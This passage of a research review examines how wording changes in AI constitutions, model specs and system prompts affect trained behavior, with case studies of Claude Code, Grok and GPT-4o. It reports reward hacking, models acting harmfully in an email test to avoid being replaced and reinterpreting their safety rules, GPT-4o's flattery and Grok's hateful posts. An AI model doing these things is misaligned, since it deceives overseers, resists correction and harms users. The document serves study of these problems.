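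1. A model whose training has made it helpful, but not careful, answers a large number of potentially harmful requests.
2. A copy of the model criticizes each answer in light of one principle, drawn at random from the constitution.
3. The original model revises the answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat several times, each time with a newly drawn principle.
4. The developers train a new model on the revised answers, along with some ordinary helpful ones.
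5. The new model writes pairs of answers to further requests, and a judging model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a randomly drawn principle.
6. The developers use these choices to train the model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers that the judge would prefer.

Suppose the constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that does not disclose personal information", and an editor adds "unnecessarily" before "disclose". In one pair of responses, A gives a courier the customer's address and B refuses. The edit affects the new model through this pair only if it changes which response the judge prefers, or how strongly.

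Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, explain how a judge's preference becomes a number. The judge assigns a probability to each answer, and the label is A's share of the total:

*t* = *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B))

The researchers then train a *preference model*, which scores each answer so that the difference between A's and B's scores reflects *t*. Finally, the assistant learns to write answers that score well. If an edit leaves *t* the same for every pair, it can't affect the assistant by this route.

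Developers can also process the labels before using them, which can weaken or strengthen an edit's effect. Kundu and colleagues used some labels unchanged. For a model built on Anthropic's older method, they limited the harmlessness labels to the range from 40% to 60%, because earlier work had found that this improved the model's behavior. For another model, they rounded each label to 0% or 100%. The table shows how each treatment changes three invented shifts in a judge's preference for response A.

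| Preference for A, old → new wording | Label unchanged | Label kept within 40–60% | Label rounded to a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 70% | 10% → 70% | 40% → 60% | B → A |
| 49% → 51% | 49% → 51% | 49% → 51% | B → A |
| 65% → 99% | 65% → 99% | 60% → 60% | A → A |

Rounding turns the barely noticeable shift in the middle row into a complete reversal and hides the large shift in the last row. Two companies could therefore make the same edit and use the same judge but get different training data if only one of them rounds.

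Drawing principles at random further dilutes the effect of an edit. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 11,230 conversations with principles drawn from a list of 58, so each principle guided only about 190 conversations. Few of those would have involved the kind of case a given edit addresses. Other training data also competes with the constitution: half of the requests in Kundu and colleagues' reinforcement learning were included to keep the model helpful. Principles can conflict too, and Anthropic researchers found that when a specification doesn't settle a conflict, the training signal becomes mixed and models resolve the conflict in different ways.

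Newer methods add more steps. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses AI to turn a constitution into a scoring rubric, write questions and candidate answers, score the answers, and choose between them. An edit to the constitution could change the rubric but have no effect on the model because none of the questions test the change. Anthropic trains Claude on documents that fit its constitution, examples of good answers to difficult questions, and a varied set of reinforcement learning tasks. It found that better-written example answers improved behavior, as did adding tool descriptions to the training data, even when the model didn't use the tools. A new model can therefore behave differently from the last one for reasons unrelated to the constitution's wording.

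### One general principle against many specific ones

In an early experiment, Kundu and colleagues tested two constitutions meant to discourage five traits in what a model says about itself, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. One preference model learned from principles written for each trait, and another learned from principles about what is good for humanity, which didn't name the traits. The questions, pairs of answers and judge were the same, so any difference between the two preference models had to come from the principles.

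The researchers tested both models on nine sets of about a thousand questions, each with a harmless answer and a risky one. The model with specific principles did slightly better on average, though the two were nearly equal on some traits. The model with general principles did worst on questions about whether an AI insists on having its own identity, choosing the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. It did better than the model with specific principles on a separate test of ordinary harmful replies, which neither set of principles targeted.

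Replacing one constitution with the other was a substantive edit by the behavioral definition, but it changed behavior more on some topics than on others. A team that tested only for stated desire for power might have called the edit cosmetic.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses a concern that Kundu and colleagues raised themselves. The model acting as judge must interpret a phrase like "good for humanity" based on its training data, and developers may find it hard to see which perspectives it favors. Replacing the judge could therefore matter as much as editing the text when the principle is general.

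The size of the preference model mattered too. The general principles seemed to work only at 175 billion parameters, the largest size tested, and performance jumped between 52 billion and 175 billion. A company that tested an edit to its constitution only on a small model to save money could miss an effect that appears in a larger one.

Kundu and colleagues also trained assistants against these scores. One assistant learned only from the good-for-humanity labels, with no examples about helpfulness. It performed best after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning, then became evasive. The constitution stayed the same throughout, so the evasiveness came from longer training. To compare two constitutions fairly, researchers have to test both assistants at the same point in training, and preferably at several points.

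The evasive assistant scored as the least harmful of three assistants on an automatic measure, but human raters rated it less harmless as training went on. The raters had been instructed to mark down evasive answers when both answers were harmless.

The two constitutions in this three-year-old experiment differed in nearly every word, so it can't show what a small edit does. The "single" principle was actually nine statements of a similar idea. The researchers drew one at random for each comparison because earlier work had found that mixing principles made preference models more robust, so changing a word in one of the nine would probably have had little effect.

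### Telling a model what to do or what to avoid

Kyrychenko and colleagues studied how principles are framed. They collected 185 principles and had a small model, Llama-3-8B, use each one to choose between two answers in 1,800 conversations. On average, the model chose the answer that people had preferred 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Principles about what an answer should do, such as being helpful, had 27% higher odds of matching people's choices than principles about what to avoid. The paper describes this as "27% more likely", which makes the effect sound bigger than it is. If a principle about what to avoid matched people's choices 55% of the time, a principle with 27% higher odds would match them about 61% of the time.

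The comparison was mostly between different principles rather than two wordings of the same one, so it gives little reason to rewrite "avoid harm" as "be safe". The principles that matched people's choices least included those against giving financial advice and against forming a relationship with the user. People may have disliked the answers that such rules favor, however the rules were worded.

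The researchers then trained a model on Anthropic's 58 principles and had another copy of Llama-3-8B compare its answers with the original model's. This time the pattern reversed, with negative principles making up eight of the ten on which the trained model did best and positive principles making up eight of the ten on which it did worst. On average, the judge preferred the trained model's answers only 45.5% of the time, so by this measure the model followed the principles slightly less well after training.

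The two parts of the study don't strictly contradict each other, because the first tests whether a judge that has just read a principle agrees with people, and the second tests whether a model trained on the principles gives answers that fit them. A principle about caution with medical advice ranked near the bottom in the first part, at 51.3%, and second from the top in the other, at 62%. A wording that works well in a prompt may not work best in training.

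The researchers also tested a large deletion by training another model on just 15 of the 58 principles, chosen statistically to be stable and overlap little. Its average score for following the full list was almost the same, at 45.9%. On a test of resistance to *jailbreaks*, attempts to trick a model out of its rules, its score rose from 0.58 to 0.68. This may be partly because each remaining principle guided about 750 conversations instead of 190. But the researchers describe only one trained model per constitution, and two training runs on the same text can also differ.

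### Rules that judges read differently

He and colleagues studied the judging step without training any model on the results. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and asked five open models whether real chatbot replies complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equal treatment and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

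*Living constitutions* (2026) notes that the quality of AI feedback is limited by the capabilities of the model that gives it. The disagreements here may have less to do with capability than with interpretation. Competent judges could read a rule against "harm" as covering only physical injury, or as also covering hurt feelings and damaged reputations. The judge models usually agreed more when He and colleagues told them how to interpret a rule, using methods borrowed from legal interpretation. An instruction to the judge can therefore change the labels without any edit to the constitution.

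The researchers also rewrote rules to reduce disagreement. They gave a single model 12 different interpretive instructions, to stand in for 12 reasonable judges, and measured disagreement by *entropy*:

*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*)

Here *P*(*y*) is the share of judges who reach verdict *y*. *D* is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. One dissenter among 12 gives 0.41. Another model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those with the lowest entropy. The table shows averages over 5,000 conversations they did not use for the rewriting.

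| The old rule: a response must... | The new rule: a response must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
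| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large effects for such short edits, but greater agreement among the judges doesn't show that the rule kept its meaning. The first three rewrites turn a duty into a ban. A strict judge could fail a soup recipe under the old rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but the recipe passes under the new rule because it doesn't promote torture. Some of the extra agreement probably came from weakening the rule so that ordinary replies passed easily. This can't be confirmed from entropy, which is zero whether all the judges say yes or all say no.

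Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for the versions in the table. The torture rewrite would still fail the different-result test that the evidence committee used, as the soup recipe shows. He et al. acknowledge that this rewrite changes the rule from denouncing torture to not endorsing it, although their discussion swaps the old and new versions.

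A company could easily describe such a rewrite as a clarification. If it trained its model on the new labels, the model might object to cruelty less often, and the company could not detect this from the higher agreement among the judges.

### The same examples, different lessons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on different versions of a specification. Before a model learns from example conversations, their method trains it on a large set of AI-written documents that discuss the specification.

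In an initial toy experiment, researchers used example chats that expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. They wrote two specifications, one for each possible reason to prefer a cheese: because it is affordable or because it is American. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then trained both copies on the same chats. The copy with the affordability specification went on to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transportation. The copy with the American specification endorsed more pro-American political positions. The researchers repeated the training four times with different random seeds, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

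So an edit to the reason for a rule can have its main effect on subjects the rule doesn't mention. Someone who tested the two models only on cheese might find no difference.

Li and colleagues then used two larger models to compare three specifications with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, another also explained the reasons for them, and the third added many detailed subrules, making it about as long as the one with explanations. In the test, each model was in charge of a company's email, discovered that the company might replace it, and had opportunities to do harm to prevent this. Both longer specifications led to less harmful behavior than the rules alone.

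The researchers also counted how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

The explanations made a clear difference even though they added no obligations. The two longer specifications were about the same length, so length doesn't explain the gap between them.

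Training on more examples may make the specification matter less. After training on up to 80,000 example conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B showed almost no harmful behavior, whether or not it had also been trained on the documents. The test had become too easy to show any remaining difference. This result doesn't directly show whether more examples would also shrink the difference between two wordings, because it only compares training with and without the documents.

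In a November 2025 study, Anthropic found that a single sentence in the training prompt could change what a model generalized from the same data. The study examined *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in its training score, for example by making a coding test pass without solving the problem. A model that learns to do this may also learn to misbehave in unrelated situations. Adding a sentence that presents the exploit as acceptable can reduce this spillover, even though the model still learns the exploit. Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*. It probably works because using the exploit then counts as following instructions rather than cheating, so the model learns a different lesson from the same action.

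The sentence looks like permission to misbehave, so a reviewer who judged it by its meaning would probably reject it. Even if the trained model does well on ordinary tests, the sentence may not be safe to use. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of spillover until a particular cue appears in the context. A team that uses such a sentence in training should test the finished model with prompts that resemble the training prompt as well as with ordinary ones.

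Training on a fixed wording can also make a model more sensitive to later edits. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) trained a model to write music that met several constraints, always stating the constraints in the same words. When the instructions were reworded, the share of pieces that met every constraint fell by 12 percentage points, compared with 5 points for the untrained model. Drawing each training prompt from three wordings removed the measurable drop, but the model did worse on one set of mixed problems. If a company repeats a rule word for word throughout training, rewording that rule in a system prompt may affect the model more than it would have before.

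### OpenAI's new Model Spec as a case

OpenAI's October 2026 reorganization of its Model Spec contains almost every kind of edit. The table draws on two summaries, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) and *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, a German news site, 2026), and on Mowshowitz's comparison of the two versions.

| Kind of edit | Examples |
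|---|---|
| Moved | The chain of command, which ranks instructions, is now part of the section on faithfulness to human intent. The principle on controlling and communicating side effects moved from root level to user level. |
| Added | Guidance on using memories and other context; a section on human oversight; defaults on social norms and on supporting people's own decisions |
| Retired | Most detailed style rules; the separate sections on loving humanity and being curious |
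| Reworded | "The assistant" became "GPT". The list of risks now separates manipulation by third parties from harmful user or developer instructions, and no longer separates misaligned goals from mistakes in carrying out a task. |
| Unchanged | The absolute prohibitions and, in essence, the order of authority |

These are all changes to the text, which OpenAI's models did not yet fully follow when it was published. KIberblick notes that only use can show how closely the models follow it. The edit as a whole therefore can't yet be classified under the behavioral definition, but some parts look more likely than others to change behavior once OpenAI trains on them.

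One such edit moved the side-effects principle between the root and user levels. Users can explicitly override user-level principles but not root-level ones. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Opus model identified no functional change, given what users could already do, but that assessment was based on the text. A direct test would train models on each version, have a user tell them not to bother about side effects, give them a task such as cleaning up a shared folder, and compare what they do.

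Mowshowitz also objects to OpenAI's description of one deletion as retiring style guidance, arguing that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. Kundu and colleagues' results give his concern some support, because their general principles about humanity improved judgments of harmful replies that the principles didn't mention. However, OpenAI trains its models differently, and other parts of the document may have the same effect as the deleted section.

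The effect of removing the style rules should be easier to observe. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version that set a warm, empathetic default tone and gave formatting guidance. The new version relies more on users' preferences. If training follows the text, the difference could appear in almost any conversation, as with an edit to a persona.

Renaming the assistant "GPT" is probably the safest edit, but "GPT" appears often in internet text, and a model may have learned associations with that name that it doesn't have with "the assistant". Only training with both versions would show whether these associations matter.

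To isolate the effect of any of these edits, OpenAI would have to train two models that differ only in the specification, ideally several times each. Comparing its next model with its current one won't be enough, because the new model will also differ in its data, size and training methods.

### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's revision of January 21, 2026 changed the form of its constitution more radically. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the old version as a simple list of principles. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the new one relies more on explaining principles and less on rigid rules, although it keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. A line-by-line comparison would mark nearly everything as new, so it would help a reviewer very little.

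*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Anthropic has some evidence that training on the constitution works, since each of its three kinds of constitutional training made the model misbehave less often in tests that tempted it to. However, those results don't compare the new document with the old list.

Li and colleagues' comparison of bare rules with explained ones is the closest available evidence on the rewrite of Claude's constitution. It suggests that moving from a list to explanations is a substantive and probably helpful edit. But their specifications were built around five rules, their models were much smaller than Claude, and their test focused on how a model reacts to being replaced.

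### Putting the new text in the prompt

Training a model for every draft of a constitution takes a lot of time and computing power. A quicker test, which takes an afternoon, is to put the old and new versions in turn in an existing model's system prompt and compare the answers. This can reveal contradictions or passages that the model misreads, but it can overestimate or underestimate how much the edit would change behavior after training.

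Testing an edit to a constitution by putting both versions in an existing model's prompt can miss the effect of a deletion. If the model trained on a constitution with a section on loving humanity, removing that section from the prompt does not undo that training. The model may then give identical answers with either prompt, while a new model that never trained on the section would behave differently. The same problem affects any edit that weakens a rule the model has already learned.

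Testing an edit in a prompt can also exaggerate its effect. A model that has just read a sentence may follow it closely, but in training the same sentence might guide fewer than 2% of the labels, and its effect might be diluted by thousands of examples about other things. Kyrychenko and colleagues' results, though they compare different measures, suggest that principles that work well in a prompt may not work well in training.

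Putting the specification in a prompt also doesn't reproduce how a model generalizes from examples. A model with the affordability specification in its prompt could simply read that it should prefer cheaper things. In Li and colleagues' experiment, models trained only on documents about the specification showed the intended values less strongly than models trained on both the documents and the cheese chats. The effect came from combining the two, and the prompt doesn't include the chats.

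Prompting is better used to test the judge than the assistant. In Constitutional AI, the judge receives the principle in its prompt, so a company can give it the old and new wordings with the same pairs of answers and see how many labels change. For the principle about personal information, the company would include many conversations in which couriers ask for addresses. If few labels change, the edit is unlikely to affect the model through them, unless rounding magnifies those changes. If many change, the company knows which conversations to look at before it pays for training.

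This check covers only the labels. If the company also uses the constitution to write documents or example answers, as Anthropic does, an edit that changes no labels can still change what the model learns from those texts. For example, a sentence explaining why the assistant should protect an address might not change which of two replies to a courier the judge chooses, but still affect how the trained model treats medical records.

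## What happened when companies changed instructions in live products

When a company edits the instructions of a product that millions of people use and the edit goes badly, it sometimes explains what happened. These accounts involve real users and full-length prompts, which tests on exam questions don't. But almost all of them are about edits that caused trouble, because companies rarely publish an investigation of a rewording that nobody noticed. The accounts are therefore evidence of what a small edit can do, but not of how often small edits matter.

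### A length limit that made code worse

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, works by calling *tools*, such as commands that read a file or run a program. While preparing it for the Opus 4.7 model in spring 2026, Anthropic found that the model was wordy, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. Among other fixes, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

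Most readers would take this instruction for a style rule, since it doesn't mention the code. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no decline on the evaluations it ran, and released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16. The company removed it four days later.

The evidence against the line came from ablation, in which engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each contributed. This time they used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

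They were looking because users had been complaining since early March, but the length limit can't explain most of those complaints. Anthropic traced them to three separate changes:

| Change | In force | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
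| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code |

Anthropic had fixed the other two faults before the length limit went live. During the four days the limit was in effect, users were also trying a new model. Their reports could hardly have shown that one line of the prompt was at fault, so the evidence against the length limit comes from the ablation.

That evidence is decent but limited. Anthropic didn't say which evaluation dropped, how many tasks it contained, or whether 3% means percentage points or a share of the old score. Running more evaluations also makes a false alarm more likely. If a harmless edit had a 5% chance of producing an apparent drop on each of 20 independent evaluations, it would produce at least one 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The same drop appeared on two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but confirming a drop this small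 takes many runs. Anthropic also said that the line hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes, which it did not list.

The text a model writes between steps probably serves partly as working notes, which may be why a limit on commentary would harm code. This is an inference, but Anthropic had already observed that the model's wordiness made it better at hard problems.

Anthropic may not have removed every brevity instruction when it withdrew the line. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a user who still found such instructions in the prompt after the announced fix and wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ treats the improvement this user reported as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the evidence seems weak. It is one person's opinion of their own workaround, and the phrases they quoted, such as "short and concise",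 aren't in the line Anthropic withdrew, so they may come from other lines that also ask for brevity.

### Anthropic's new controls

After the incident, Anthropic announced tighter controls on edits to Claude Code's system prompt:

- It will run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change.
- It will keep using ablation to find out what each line does.
- It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
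- It has told its developers to apply instructions written for one model only to that model.
- Changes that could make the assistant less capable will also get a trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

Testing every edit thoroughly matters because the length limit looked minor, and a company that thoroughly tests only the edits that look major will miss the next one like it. A gradual release also helps because the company can compare users on the old prompt with users on the new one over the same days. In March and April, by contrast, Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

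Anthropic also promised that more of its staff would use the exact version the public gets. It did not promise to announce every prompt change, which one commenter quoted by InfoQ wanted. The commenter objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results obtained with one system prompt and then changed the prompt without telling anyone.

### Deleting most of the same prompt

Three months later, Anthropic made a far larger edit to the same product. Its engineer Thariq Shihipar reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

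One of the rules it replaced was about comments, the notes programmers leave in code for human readers. The old prompt told Claude to "default to writing no comments" and limited any comment to "one short line max". The new one says "Write code that reads like the surrounding code", including in how many comments it has. Shihipar explains that older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted a strict rule that was sometimes wrong. He says newer models have better judgment and don't need the rule.

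The old rules had also begun to conflict. Anthropic looked at records of its own staff using Claude Code and found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the user and other instruction files each had their own rule. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder to do so.

Anthropic moved its guidance on code review and verification out of the system prompt and into separate files, which Claude opens when it needs them. It also moved instructions for using tools into the descriptions of those tools. Some of the other deleted text was repetition. So although the system prompt shrank by 80%, the model lost less guidance than that figure suggests.

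These two edits can't show whether length matters. Adding two short limits in April did harm and removing most of the prompt in July did not, but too much else changed between them. The April edit ran on Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and the July edit ran on newer models. Shihipar's explanation implies that the July deletion would have gone worse on older models, which needed the rules. To learn anything about length, Anthropic would have to run both edits on the same model with the same evaluations.

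Shihipar doesn't name the evaluations behind the July result or give the smallest loss they could have detected. This matters because the April length limit also showed no loss in weeks of testing, until Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations. The July tests were probably better, given what the company had promised in the meantime.

An edit can also change behavior without changing a score. Anthropic replaced the rule on comments because it wanted Claude to write comments differently. If Claude did, the edit was substantive by the behavioral definition, even if every coding score stayed the same.

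A team that divided its reviewing time in proportion to the number of words changed would have spent nearly all of it on the July edit and almost none on the April edit, the one Anthropic had to withdraw.

At least some parts of the prompt for Anthropic's chat assistant have changed in a similar direction. Breunig's *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) compares leaked prompts for Fable 5.0 and 5.1. The older prompt suggested one tool call for a single fact and five to ten for deeper research. The newer one reads "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more". Breunig suspects that the newer model had followed the numbers too literally. Other parts of the prompt grew, such as the definition of which financial details are sensitive. Breunig says he is guessing at the reasons, and he compared the prompts, not the models' behavior.

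### An instruction that xAI kept private

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It answers posts on the social network X when users tag it, so its mistakes are unusually public.

For several hours on May 14, 2025, Grok brought up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one where a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) includes xAI's explanation that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

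xAI did not disclose the wording. The version that circulated came from Grok, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, which warns that a chatbot may make such things up. In that version, the instruction told Grok to treat the claim as real and to work it into its answers "even if the query is unrelated". If this is accurate, Grok simply did as instructed, and the case is no evidence that small edits have surprising side effects. If it isn't, nobody outside the company knows what kind of edit it was.

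The company then began to publish Grok's system prompts, which let outsiders follow the next round of edits line by line.

### Eleven old lines in July

Since May 2025, xAI had used Grok's prompt to warn it not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Around July 6, xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. xAI also added a line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated.

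By July 8, Grok was praising Hitler, posting antisemitic stereotypes and calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) attributed this behavior to the weekend's update and quoted the line about politically incorrect claims. This was a reasonable guess, since the line was new, public and relevant to what Grok was posting.

xAI later blamed a different text. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, it said, a software update had begun to append a set of outdated instructions. *Groks instructies*, a page that reposts the company's full statement, lists 11 of them. They included orders to mention relevant news, to reply in the language of the post and to give no links. One told Grok to stick to "truth-seeking and neutrality". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline.

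The company then ran ablations to find out which lines were responsible. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it blamed three:

- a line saying that Grok speaks bluntly and doesn't mind offending "people who are politically correct"
- an instruction to take in the "tone, context and language of the post" and mirror them in the reply
- an instruction to answer "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not repeat what the original post had already said

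The second of these lines reads like ordinary style advice, but its effect depended on the thread Grok was replying to. On most posts the effect was probably ordinary, while in a thread full of Nazi posts, reflecting the tone means sounding like a Nazi. xAI said the instruction led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused. A test on friendly messages would have missed this problem. Comparing two versions of the published prompt would also have missed it, because the software added the lines separately.

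xAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it. The company published no figures from its ablations, such as how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line. Timing doesn't settle the matter either. The published line about politically incorrect claims was in force during the same 16 hours, and xAI removed it on July 8 as well. Engadget notes that Grok sometimes brought up Nazis without any prompting from users, which fits poorly with the idea that it was only mirroring them. xAI also had a motive to prefer this account, since a software fault is less embarrassing than a deliberate edit that went wrong.

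Later edits provide some further evidence. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces lines from xAI's public record of changes, where the deletion is dated July 9. The table combines these lines with the dates in xAI's statement and the news reports.

| Date in July 2025 | Edit to Grok's instructions on X |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Added: treat subjective views from the media as biased; don't avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims |
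| 7 | Software update appends 11 old lines, which xAI later deletes |
| 8 or 9 | Deleted: the line on politically incorrect claims |
| 12 | Added: responses "can be politically incorrect" if well substantiated |
| 15 | Deleted: a line on dry humor, vulgarity and not parroting "the crap from context". Added: answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" |

Within days, xAI restored much the same permission that outsiders had blamed. If that permission had been enough to produce the Nazi posts, they should have returned with it. Their absence supports xAI's account, but only weakly, because the company had also said it was blocking hate speech before Grok could post it, which could have hidden a relapse. Most likely, the appended lines mattered a great deal, and the published line may have made their effect worse.

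xAI checked the repair by running Grok on simulations of the posts and threads that had triggered the problem. Incidents are useful for such tests because they supply inputs that nobody had thought to try, but a repair that works on those inputs may still fail on others.

The incident also affected Grok's behavior through the web. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched online and found the "MechaHitler" meme. In a July post, the programmer Willison (2025) quotes the instruction xAI added, that on questions about Grok's identity "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". xAI later appended "even when asked". The surname problem may have arisen without any edit to the prompt, because Grok could start giving that answer once the meme was online.

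### Forty-one political questions

According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper's reporters later tested Grok with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. They used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago.

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

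By July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the *Times* passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Of the 41 answers, then, at least 21 had moved right and about 14 had moved left. Someone who looked only at the difference might see a net shift of about seven answers, when about 35 had moved.

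heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the "MechaHitler" posts shifted Grok's political answers markedly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. That update was probably the one that deleted the line on politically incorrect claims. If so, removing a single sentence visibly shifted a whole set of political answers in the direction a reader would expect.

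This test is better evidence about wording than the story of the Nazi posts, because the reporters could ask the same questions under different prompts. A business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions also gave more neutral answers, which further suggests that the instructions affected the answers. But the summaries don't report how much the answers varied when the prompt stayed the same, so some of the roughly 35 shifts may be noise. The test also used the published prompts without the threads that Grok reads on X, so it shows how the edits affected survey answers but not what caused the Nazi posts on July 8.

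Removing an instruction doesn't always restore the old behavior. xAI had earlier added lines to Grok's prompt to keep it from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that Grok's answers on the subject stayed softened after xAI removed those lines. Something else had presumably changed too, but no one could tell what from xAI's published prompt.

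### The wrong suspect in GPT-4o

With an update to the GPT-4o model that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively. It praised bad ideas, and OpenAI later said the chatbot had also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, announced a first fix a few days later and said the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Outsiders had extracted the system prompt before and after the fix, and Willison (2025) published a comparison. The old prompt included "Try to match the user’s vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", and the new one included "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

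OpenAI later said that the "vibe" sentence wasn't the cause, but the evidence against it had looked strong. The sentence plausibly described the fault, it disappeared with the fix, and an insider had blamed the system message. The next day Willison wrote that OpenAI hadn't confirmed the explanation, but that he had decided to believe it since OpenAI hadn't denied it either. He added a correction to his first post after OpenAI's statement and after other observers had pointed out that the sentence had been in the prompt for much longer.

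The comparison showed what OpenAI changed when it tried to stop the flattery, but people were asking what had started it. Finding that out would require comparing the prompts from before and after April 25. An instruction against flattery can reduce it whatever the cause, so OpenAI's use of a prompt edit in the fix is weak evidence that a prompt edit caused the problem.

OpenAI itself attributed the sycophancy to training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. It presented this as an early assessment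 and didn't publish separate tests of each change.

The update had generally done well in automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI required before release measured flattery. As with the length limit in Claude Code, the problem was in behavior the tests didn't measure.

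OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27. The next day, it began restoring the previous model, a process that took about 24 hours. Users who noticed an improvement that week could not have known which change caused it.

The "vibe" sentence may still have contributed to the flattery. It can't explain the sudden change alone, since the previous model had apparently received the same sentence without behaving this way. But a model trained to please might respond to an instruction to match the user's mood with more flattery than its predecessor did, which would fit McLaughlin's remark. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the new model without the sentence and see how much of the flattery remained.

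### Shifts without an explanation in late 2026

In the fall of 2026, several chatbots changed their behavior without any public explanation. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same political questions to five chatbot setups twice a day from September 13 to October 12. Each had to score 40 actions by US presidents, from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial), and 15 imagined reforms. He used the consumer apps, where the company decides which model and system prompt a user gets.

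Most scores were stable, but he found three breaks:

- **Mistral's chatbot** changed on September 27, when the company moved his account to a new interface. The average size of its scores for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, it became less confident, and its comments grew to about three times their former length. In the app, the main sign of the change was a renamed option.
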